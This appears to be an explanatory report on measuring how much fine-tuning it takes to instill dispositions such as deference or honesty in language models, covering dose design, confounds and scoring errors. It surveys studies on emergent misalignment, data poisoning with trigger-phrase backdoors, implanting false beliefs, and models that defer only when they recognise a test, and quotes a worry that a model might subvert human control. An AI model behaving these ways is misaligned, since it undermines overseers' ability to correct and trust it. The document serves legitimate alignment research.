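# Measuring how much training it takes to instill a disposition in a language model

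## What is being measured, and why it matters

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to behave as they want, for example to tell the truth or to stop when its operator tells it to. Each of these is a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many prompts (the text that a user or a program gives the model). To find out how much training a disposition needs, researchers train copies of one model on different amounts of material and test every copy on the same prompts.

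Good training examples cost money to write, so knowing how many a disposition requires helps with budgeting. Researchers are mainly interested, though, in comparing dispositions. Some expect that deference, the disposition to accept instruction, correction and shutdown from the people entitled to give them, is easier to train into a model than a full set of good values. If they are right, deference should need fewer examples.

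### Dispositions, skills and single behaviors

The word "disposition" comes from philosophy, where the standard example is a glass that is fragile even while it sits untouched on a shelf. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes a disposition as a persisting state whose characteristic behavior need not occur. Similarly, a model can be disposed to accept shutdown even if nobody has ever tried to shut it down, and accepting it once is only weak evidence of that disposition.

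Behavior can mislead us about a disposition, because dispositions can be masked or mimicked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) illustrates masking with a fragile glass that would not break if struck, because it is inside packing material. It illustrates mimicking with a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but would still end up in pieces if struck, because someone nearby who hates styrofoam would hear the sound and tear the dish apart. Similarly, an instruction to flatter the customer can mask a language model's disposition to be honest, and a model that accepts correction only when it recognizes a test mimics deference.

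A researcher can measure a disposition only as a rate. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman hold that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C when it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. This account suits language models well because it allows for degrees, so one model can be more disposed to tell the truth than another, and because researchers can apply it by collecting prompts on which the disposition matters, running the model on them and counting how often it does M. The account's main difficulty also applies to language models. It is hard to say what a proportion of all possible cases would be, or how much each case should weigh, and a researcher who picks a set of 200 prompts settles both questions by that choice.

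Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that more skill always improves performance, whereas a disposition can be too weak or too strong. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 for the first and $5 for the third). An overcautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

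In a standard model of test-taking, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's skill, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. To model a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues let θ be the strength of the tendency, multiply two such functions, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

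They also wrote deliberately easy test questions, so that a lack of skill would not be mistaken for a tendency. This matters particularly for honesty, because a model that names the wrong capital out of ignorance has not lied. The upper limit matters just as much in practice. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two harmlessness figures for its model Beam, which refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Anyone who tracked only the first figure could raise it to 100% by training the model to refuse everything.

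These tendencies persist when a model is given a persona, but a few lines of instruction can outweigh them. *EigenBench* (2025) describes a test with five models, each under five personas (neutral, utilitarian, taoist, empathetic and corporate). The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the models' value-alignment scores and the underlying model for the other 21%. A fair comparison of two trained copies therefore has to give both the same instructions.

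### How training changes a model

A language model's behavior depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the training program goes through ordinary text and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token, a word or part of a word, more likely. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but may well answer a question with more questions.

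Supervised fine-tuning applies the same method to prompts paired with answers for the model to reproduce. Often, training adjusts the model using only its predictions of the answer, as in the fine-tuning runs of *SPT* (2026). Preference optimization needs two answers to each prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the model's probabilities at the start of the stage.

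In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The score, or reward, may come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right, or from people's preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes how developers encode the preferences people show into a reward function and then update the language model to maximize it. Each attempt by the model is called a rollout. Reflection AI generated more than 100 million rollouts for Beam in four weeks.

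Measuring how much training it takes to instill a disposition requires training many copies of a model, and adjusting every parameter in each copy takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources needed by training far fewer parameters. The researcher freezes the original parameters and, for a large table of numbers W, trains two thin tables B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

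A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. Some developers release one after every stage. The OLMo 2 models in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for example, come as a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after DPO and a final version, so outsiders can test for a disposition at each point. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. A random seed is the number that fixes these chance elements, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave differently. Careful experimenters therefore repeat each run with several seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) sets a good example by comparing checkpoints under fixed training conditions and reporting the outcome for every seed.

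Finally, the test prompts should be held out, meaning absent from the training set. Otherwise a model could score well by reciting.

### Dose and response

Pharmacologists measure a drug's potency by giving different amounts to comparable subjects, keeping everything else the same, and plotting the effect against the amount. The effect typically rises from its level with no drug to a ceiling that larger doses do not raise. The half-maximal dose is the amount that produces an effect halfway between these two levels. The same design can be used for a language model, where the dose is the amount of training aimed at a disposition and the response is the rate at which the model shows that disposition on test prompts. Each point on the dose-response curve is one trained model or checkpoint. The response at dose zero is the starting rate.

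### Eighty texts and GPT-3

The first clear case dates from 2021, when Solaiman and Dennison tried to change how OpenAI's GPT-3 models answered sensitive questions, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They chose eight topics and wrote a position on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model was supposed to oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

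Solaiman and Dennison then assembled 80 questions, with answers of 40 to 340 words by a professional writer. Seventy of the questions covered history, science, technology and government policy ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?"). Only the other ten directly addressed topics on which the model had done badly. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the set came to about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of the 570 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-3. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, training each on two passes through the set.

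The comparison models were the untouched base models and control models trained on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. Every model answered 40 questions, five per topic, three times each. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it fit the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, scored the same answers for toxicity.

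Ratings rose on all eight topics, and they rose more in larger models. Toxicity showed the same pattern: the largest model was the most toxic before fine-tuning and the least toxic after it, with the control model in between. Skills hardly moved. On 12 of 18 capability tests the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its earlier score. Its average ratings by topic were these:

| Topic | Before | After | Rise |
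|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behavior | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilization | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The data do not support the conclusion that opposition to terrorism is hard to train and a relaxed view of beauty is easy. Solaiman and Dennison print five of the examples they aimed at weak topics. Two concern beauty or likeability and none concerns terrorism, so the topics probably did not get equal amounts of training. Terrorism also started with the highest rating, so it had the least room to rise, although health started almost as high and gained 1.36. And because each topic has only five questions,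 one odd question can shift its average considerably.

The training may have instilled dispositions or just a few stock answers. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80 texts, which is evidence against recitation. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the model drew on similar writing from its pretraining. However, the control is weaker than it looks because the snippets were plain passages without questions. Part of the advantage over the control models may therefore come from practice at answering questions in a measured tone, whatever the values in the answers.

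PALMS also does not provide a dose-response curve, because its ratings of values cover only two doses, zero and 80 examples. A preliminary trial with the largest model varied the number of examples, but it tracked punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question. Those measures mostly leveled off at around 60 examples. Solaiman and Dennison give no ratings of values at 20 or 40 examples. They suggest that larger models should need fewer examples for the same change, but they are therefore extrapolating from the larger effects those models showed at a fixed dose.

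The comparison between training examples and drug doses has a limit, because training examples differ depending on who writes them, while a milligram of a drug is the same whoever measures it. The paper's appendix reports that in a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the training texts herself, and the resulting model gave poorer answers that also tended to be more biased.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts.

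### What a count of examples could settle

Results like these raise the question of which dispositions take the least training to instill. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training models only for deference, usually called corrigibility, and leaving values to the people in charge. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that deference is robust as models grow because it is conceptually simple. By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants its model Claude to have good values and to be honest, thoughtful and caring about the world, as well as helpful.

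Counting examples seems like a way to test whether deference is easier to train than values. A researcher could build one training set for each, train copies of the same base model on 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples from each set, and compare how many examples each takes to bring the responses to the same level. If deference consistently took fewer examples across different models, training-set writers and tests, a developer would have good reason to expect it to take less training under similar conditions. It would also be useful to learn that the advantage disappeared whenever someone else wrote the examples.

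The number of training examples needed to instill a disposition would not settle which disposition to aim for. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter framed that choice as corrigibility against virtue, and the worry there was that a model with its own long-term goals might decide to subvert human control for the greater good. A low count also doesn't show that a disposition will last. A disposition that takes hold after 50 examples might disappear after 50 examples of something else, and Potham and Harms's hypothesis concerns what happens to deference as models become more capable, which the count doesn't measure. A model could also pass the test without having the disposition, by deferring only when it detects that it is being tested.

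Even a large, repeatable difference would need an explanation. Deference might be simpler to learn. But the base model might also have already deferred on half the prompts, or the deference test might have had easier questions.

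## Counting the dose in examples, tokens, repeats and shares

A researcher who trains copies of a model on 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples appears to vary one thing but in fact varies several. Training programs work through examples in batches and adjust the model's parameters once per batch. Each adjustment is a step, and a full pass through the training set is an epoch, so

steps = unique examples × epochs ÷ batch size.

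With a batch size of 10, one epoch over 10 examples takes one step, and one epoch over 300 takes 30. If the copy trained on 300 examples defers more often, the cause may be the greater variety of situations in its training set, or simply that its parameters were updated 30 times instead of once.

A confound is anything that changes along with the dose and could produce the same response. Researchers vary the dose in four main ways, each with its own confound:

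| Design | What varies | What stays constant | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing subsets | Unique examples | Source of the examples, epochs | Steps and tokens rise too |
| Growing share | Share of examples that show the disposition | Total examples, steps | Examples without the disposition become fewer |
| Constant steps | Unique examples | Steps, batch size | Each example repeats more often in the smaller sets |
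| Constant tokens | Number of examples | Total tokens trained on | Examples get shorter as they get more numerous |

### Growing subsets of one dataset

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how much text it takes to make a model believe a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. They had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the claim was true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on subsets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Belief in wilder claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, kept increasing with more documents. The study measured beliefs rather than dispositions, but the same design applies to both.

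At the study's typical batch size of eight, one epoch of 40,000 documents takes 5,000 steps, and one epoch of 500 takes about 60. So we can't tell from the curve whether the model needed thousands of different documents or just thousands of steps.

Nesting the subsets, so that each smaller set is contained in the next larger one, helps because a larger dose then differs from a smaller one only by the examples it adds. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) did this with sets of 200 to 51,200 examples in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. If each set is instead drawn separately at random, a set of 30 could beat a set of 100 just because it happened to contain better examples.

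A variant that needs less compute uses a single training run and tests its checkpoints. Much of the evidence here concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported this disposition in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tracked it through a single epoch of 5,400 code examples, or 43 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 and showed no significant misalignment, but its alignment fell sharply after that.

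Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task. But they trained for a single epoch, so every additional step also added new examples. With batches of 128, the model had seen 1,024 pieces of insecure code by step 8 and 5,120 by step 40. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more steps from that of more examples.

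The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, usually falls toward the end of a run. Unlike a finished run, a checkpoint from the middle has also missed those last small adjustments. Kopiczko and colleagues avoided this problem by training every configuration from the start with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

### A growing share of a fixed dataset

Keeping the dataset the same size also keeps the number of steps the same. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied how many of them were bad. Mild misalignment required 75% of the examples to be insecure when the data was code, but only 25% to be subtly wrong when it was health advice.

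Each bad example in this design replaces a good one, so going from 25% to 75% adds 3,000 bad answers and removes 3,000 good ones. The resulting change in the model's behavior may come as much from the removal as from the addition. For the same reason, a deference curve from this design would depend on what fills the rest of the dataset. Arithmetic filler probably has little effect on deference, but if the filler is answers in which the model argues with its operator, the researcher is varying two opposed doses at once.

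A researcher can separate the effect of count from that of share by holding the number of relevant examples constant and adding other material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, did this with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Raising the amount of clean data a hundredfold also made little difference when they fine-tuned existing models, so in both settings whether a model learned the backdoor depended on the count of these examples rather than their share.

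When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned material, in which case the number of documents was partly a proxy for the number of steps.

Adding clean data can even strengthen an effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Training on only the original 5,000 for the same number of steps still produced no German. Their explanation is that the model learns from the ordinary lists that the name distinguishes the 5,000.

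There is good reason to doubt that these results carry over to a broad disposition such as honesty. A trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so nothing there trains the model to respond to it differently. Honesty has no trigger, and nearly every other example in the mix shows the model answering somebody, truthfully or not, so those examples can affect the same behavior. Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data.

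In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when they told it to write its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training examples, the rate was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture and 25.0% when it made up 90%. For GPT-4.1, these rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

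Making ordinary conversation a tenth of the training data almost removed the broad disposition, while the version tied to coding cues survived heavy dilution, much as a backdoor does. The share of examples that teach a disposition therefore probably matters when the disposition has to show up on all sorts of prompts. A report that a model needed "500 examples of honesty" means little unless it also gives the amount and kind of other data in the training set.

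### A constant number of steps

To compare a training set of 2,000 examples with one of 40,000 on variety alone, a researcher can train a model on each for 5,000 steps at a batch size of eight, which covers the smaller set 20 times and the larger set once. Slocum and colleagues also ran this comparison. They could cut the number of unique documents substantially without weakening belief in the more plausible false claims, but not in the implausible ones. Belief in one implausible claim fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 repeated documents replaced 40,000 fresh ones.

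By contrast, Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating examples worked better than using new ones. They trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions for 51,200 steps, with one example per step. Thirty-two passes through 1,600 examples gave an average accuracy of 39% on three hard mathematics and science tests, compared with 17% for a single pass through 51,200 examples. The result is more convincing because they chose the learning rate to suit the single pass.

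That experiment measured a skill, though, and part of the gain came from the models learning to finish their answers. After one pass, they finished only 24% of their answers before running out of space, compared with nearly 89% after 32 passes. A deference test that gives credit for a stock phrase such as "I'll stop here" could show the same advantage for repeats, even if the model were no more likely to defer in situations it had not seen.

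In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found a much lower limit on useful repetition, using data from four customers of their company, Baseten. After about two epochs, their models got worse at predicting held-out examples, the judged quality of their answers stopped improving, and they began to lose their general ability to follow instructions. Repeats therefore can't be converted into new examples at a fixed rate. Depending on the material and the test, a repeat can help more than a new example or make the model worse.

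The number of unique examples is also ambiguous, since 40,000 paraphrases of one paragraph are all different strings of text. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. Diversity made little difference when they asked the model about the false claim directly, but a large difference on indirect questions, such as estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, where the model had to work out what hotter ovens would imply. Indirect questions are the better test of a disposition, because a disposition is supposed to hold in situations that the training set doesn't cover. An experiment with few distinct situations could therefore show that a low dose produces deference on familiar prompts without revealing that unfamiliar prompts require a much higher one.

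### A constant number of tokens

The same number of examples can contain very different amounts of text. O'Neill and colleagues took 5,000 examples from each of their four customers, and the average number of tokens per answer differed by a factor of 18 to 23.

Training sets with similar numbers of examples can differ greatly in tokens, which can undermine a comparison. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether documents or question-and-answer pairs are better at instilling compassion for animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents and another on about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs. On their 26-question test, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other 40.4%. But the documents contained 5.12 million tokens, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the question-and-answer pairs. Brazilek and Tidmarsh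 acknowledge that they cannot attribute the gap to the format alone.

Matching the tokens would have made the number of examples unequal, because a fixed token total holds fewer long examples than short ones. The answers averaged 74 tokens, so it would take about 69,000 answers to equal the documents. One model would then learn from 69,000 situations and the other from 2,500. Cutting the documents instead would leave only about 93 of them.

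*A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues, 2025) defines the volume of a dataset as V = N × L, where N is the number of examples and L is their average length in tokens. It models accuracy as A·V^β·M^γ + E, where M is model size and A, β, γ and E are fitted constants. One hundred examples of 1,000 tokens and 1,000 examples of 100 tokens have the same V, so with the same constants the formula predicts the same accuracy for both. But the paper's experiments indicate that a dataset's composition significantly affects how much a model gains per token. Two datasets of equal volume can therefore need different constants, so volume alone is not enough to describe a dose.

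Counting tokens instead of documents sometimes reconciles results that look inconsistent. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes models that had good recall of a false claim after about one million tokens of training. Its documents averaged 2,000 tokens, so the models saw roughly 500 of them, far fewer than the 2,000 to 10,000 that Slocum and colleagues needed. But Slocum and colleagues' documents were only about 500 tokens long, so they used one to five million tokens. The models and tests differed, so the agreement is only rough, but the results are much closer in tokens than in documents.

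A token count also needs a rule about which tokens to include. When a model trains only on the answers, a long prompt with a short answer adds few training tokens. The choice of which tokens to train on can also change the effect of training. When Slocum and colleagues wrote their false claims into conversations, training on both sides worked as well as training on documents, but training on the assistant's side alone worked less well.

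The choice of unit matters especially when comparing training for deference with training for good values. An example of accepting shutdown may need only one sentence, while an example of weighing two people's interests may need 300 words. Matching the number of examples would therefore give the model trained on good values far more text, while matching the number of tokens would give the one trained on deference far more situations. A careful experimenter would run both comparisons and trust a difference only if it appears in each.

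### Why examples are not equal units

Even examples of the same length and on the same subject can differ greatly in their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to 44 general questions were misaligned. They then used training data attribution to estimate how much each example contributed to the misalignment. This method compares the parameter change that training on an example would produce with the change that would make misaligned answers more likely, and rates the example as more influential the more closely the two match.

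To check these estimates, Paulo and colleagues retrained the model on selected subsets of the data, with 12 runs for each subset. One subset containing 5% of the examples, about 295, produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another of the same size produced only about 20%.

One of the most influential examples tells a person returning to work after three years to claim to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' Excel course to an experienced business analyst. Both are bad advice, but only the first is outrageous. However, when Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for obvious qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence, the ratings correlated only moderately with influence.

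If the dose is counted in weighted examples, the weights depend on the model, because an example that has a large effect on one model may have little effect on another. Attribution scores from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice.

Random selection partly solves this problem. A random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set, so strong and weak examples seem to balance out reasonably well at that size. They may not balance out in small sets picked by hand, such as the 80 texts that Solaiman and Dennison used on GPT-3. Random selection also doesn't help if the whole pool is strong or weak. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three language models write documents from identical templates. Training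 on these documents gave compassion scores of 46.7% for those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. They trained only once on each set, so some of the difference may be chance.

A deference set could work better than a values set of the same size just because its author wrote more vivid examples. Several authors should therefore write examples of both dispositions, and the experimenter should draw several random subsets at each size. If results differ as much between two authors' deference sets as they do between deference and values sets, the experiment has not shown that either disposition is easier to train.

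### What makes a dose reproducible

The same examples can give different doses, because the training settings determine how much each example changes the model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on the same data but cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task.

The right learning rate depends on which parameters the researcher trains. O'Neill and colleagues found that low-rank adapters worked best at about 33 times the learning rate that suited training every parameter. The adapter's rank, which is the width of the two thin tables that the researcher trains, also matters. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, an adapter of rank 1 did much worse than one of rank 64 after a single epoch, but training the rank 1 adapter for ten epochs restored strong belief. Both models had trained on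 40,000 documents, so the document count alone does not explain why one believed the claim after a single epoch and the other hardly did.

According to *Propensities Please*, the exact settings matter little as long as the number of tokens per claim and the total movement of the model's parameters stay constant. This is a general remark about training runs that implant beliefs, and it may not hold for dispositions. But parameter movement is easy to compute and would be worth reporting alongside the settings, particularly because researchers also track how far a model has moved in reinforcement learning, where dose is usually measured in steps.

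A usable description of a dose gives the number of unique examples, the number of epochs, the number of tokens the model learned from and whether they include the prompts, the batch size, the learning rate and its schedule, and the rank of the adapter. Paulo and colleagues come close to this standard. They report that they trained rank-32 adapters on 5,900 examples for one epoch, in batches of 16, and that the models learned only from the answers. The learning rate rose to 0.0001 over ten steps and then fell steadily to zero.

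Such details can change how a reader interprets a result. Paulo and colleagues found that 1% of their data was too little to cause much misalignment. At their settings, 1% is 59 examples, or about four steps, so the run would end before a ten-step warm-up brought the learning rate to its full value. When they repeated the most influential 1% until the number of steps matched the full run, those 59 examples recovered most of the misalignment.

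A description of the dose should also cover what other data the model was trained on and in what order. Dubiński and colleagues trained some models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. These models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

A report should also say who or what wrote the examples, how many the researchers discarded and why, and whether they drew the smaller sets at random. If the researchers revised the examples after seeing test results, they should give the number of rounds, because 100 examples that have been through five rounds of revision are a different dose from the first 100 someone wrote.

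## Scoring the response and knowing its error

A dose-response curve plots the dose on the horizontal axis and the response on the vertical axis. A researcher who wants to score deference as the response has to write questions that a deferential model and a defiant one would answer differently, collect answers, and decide which ones count as deferential. Each of these choices, as well as chance, can change the curve.

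### Questions, answers and wordings

The easiest test to run is a questionnaire, in which the model rates how much it agrees with statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion". But models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior poorly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire items into situations in which a user asks for advice, and compared 25 models' self-ratings with the advice they gave. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between self-description and behavior.

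Taubenfeld and colleagues scored the advice by sampling 20 free-form answers to each situation and having another language model, the judge, sort each answer into one of two actions or a neutral category. The score is the share of answers that recommend the action showing the trait. They checked 100 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with all of them. But they had told the models to commit to one action, so the scores don't measure how often a model would hedge without that instruction. A deference test with the same instruction would miss a model that accepts shutdown only under certain conditions.

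Many researchers also ask each question in several wordings, in case a model reacts to one odd phrase. How much the wording matters depends on the test. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), rewording a political questionnaire changed the size, and sometimes the direction, of the differences between a model's answers in different languages. But *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that rewording clinical cases changed three leading models' decisions no more often than repeating the same wording did. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) may explain the difference, since it found that models' self-descriptions were moderately sensitive to wording, while their decisions in scenarios were very stable.

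Paraphrasing a question doesn't show how much the answers depend on context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), rewording a question about which country the model preferred shifted its answers far less than asking it to answer in a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. A model may also be playing a role that the prompt suggests, so its answers to that prompt may be weak evidence of what it does elsewhere.

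### The probability of a chosen word

Drawing 20 answers to hundreds of questions gets expensive when a researcher wants to test every checkpoint. A cheaper method calculates how likely the model is to open its reply with a particular word. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, used it to study how a model picks up a trait from training data that never mention it, such as a fondness for dragons from number lists that a dragon-loving model wrote. They used N = 50 prompts like "What is your favorite animal?" and computed

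P(trait) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ P(v | pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the i-th prompt and v runs through the spellings of the word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. If a spelling takes several tokens, P(v | pᵢ) is the product of their probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The result has no sampling noise, and it registers changes that sampled answers would rarely show. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% by sampling would take thousands of answers.

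The formula gives a score near zero to a reply that begins "My favorite animal is the dragon". Training that only made a model's answers shorter could therefore raise P(trait) without changing any preference. To guard against such side effects, Yanagisawa and colleagues also fine-tuned control models on data from a teacher with no assigned favorite. The control models' trait probabilities drifted too, and fluctuated most for the animals that were most probable before training. A rise over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence of a changed preference unless it exceeds the drift in the control models.

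The method also fails for traits that are spread across a whole reply. The same researchers tested whether a model had picked up a habit of answering in French by running a language classifier on its replies to 100 English questions. Deference is more like the French habit than the favorite animal, because a reply can open with "Of course" and then argue against being shut down.

Some scorers rescale the probabilities of the permitted answers to add up to 1, which can turn a meaningless reading into a plausible number. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as answers. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely next token was a letter from A to D, because the model was about to answer the quoted question instead. The five permitted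 numbers typically had a combined probability of about one in a quadrillion, but rescaling still produced a forecast.

Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted readers' success no better than chance. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the forecasts became somewhat informative. A researcher who scores deference by comparing "Yes" with "No" should therefore add up the two probabilities before rescaling them, and let the model write freely on some prompts to see whether it would say either. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) points out that even a permitted token can mislead, because an opening "A" may not mean option A.

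### What the judge gets wrong

Using a judge on free-form answers avoids these problems but adds the judge's own errors. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge 141 answers from a safety test. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding questions does not reduce the error from the choice of judge. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual error bars, which ignore such choices, were 53% to 70% too small.

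Judges are also generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harms such as violence, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

The judge's errors can distort comparisons between dispositions. Suppose the judge recognizes a deferential answer with probability s and mistakes a defiant answer for a deferential one with probability f. If the true rate of deference is p, the measured rate is f + (s − f)p, so the measured change between two doses is the true change multiplied by s − f. A true rise of 30 points would be measured as 27 points with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, but as 18 points with s = 0.80 and f = 0.20. If the judge had the first pair of rates for deference and the second for kindness, deference would appear easier to train even if both had risen equally.

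Judge errors that change with the dose can create a rise in the curve where there is none, while constant errors only flatten it. For example, training often makes answers longer or more confident, and judges tend to favor such answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a judge that agreed substantially with human raters but still produced a false result that looked highly significant. The paper recommends having people label a random sample of the answers and using the judge's errors on that sample to correct the full result. For a dose-response curve, the sample should include answers from every dose, since the errors may differ between doses.

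### Kaplan's series of doses

Kaplan (2026) took unusual care over these errors while measuring a series of doses in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The training set always contained 6,000 medical questions, and the dose was the percentage of correct answers that Kaplan replaced with subtly harmful ones. Each larger dose included the harmful answers from the smaller ones, and every model trained for the same number of steps.

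Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on these sets. Qwen3.5-9B has an optional phase in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no such phase. The tests covered three dispositions, none of them medical. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, tested self-interest, meaning whether the model would take resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needed. Another 30, also in six wordings each, tested whether the model accepted being stopped or modified, which is a large part of deference. The last 35 were plainly harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

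The judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sorted the answers into fixed categories, and the response was the share of answers in the category Kaplan designated as aligned. On the oversight questions, only unconditional acceptance counted as aligned. An answer that accepted shutdown with conditions scored the same as a refusal, so a more lenient rule could produce a different curve from the same answers.

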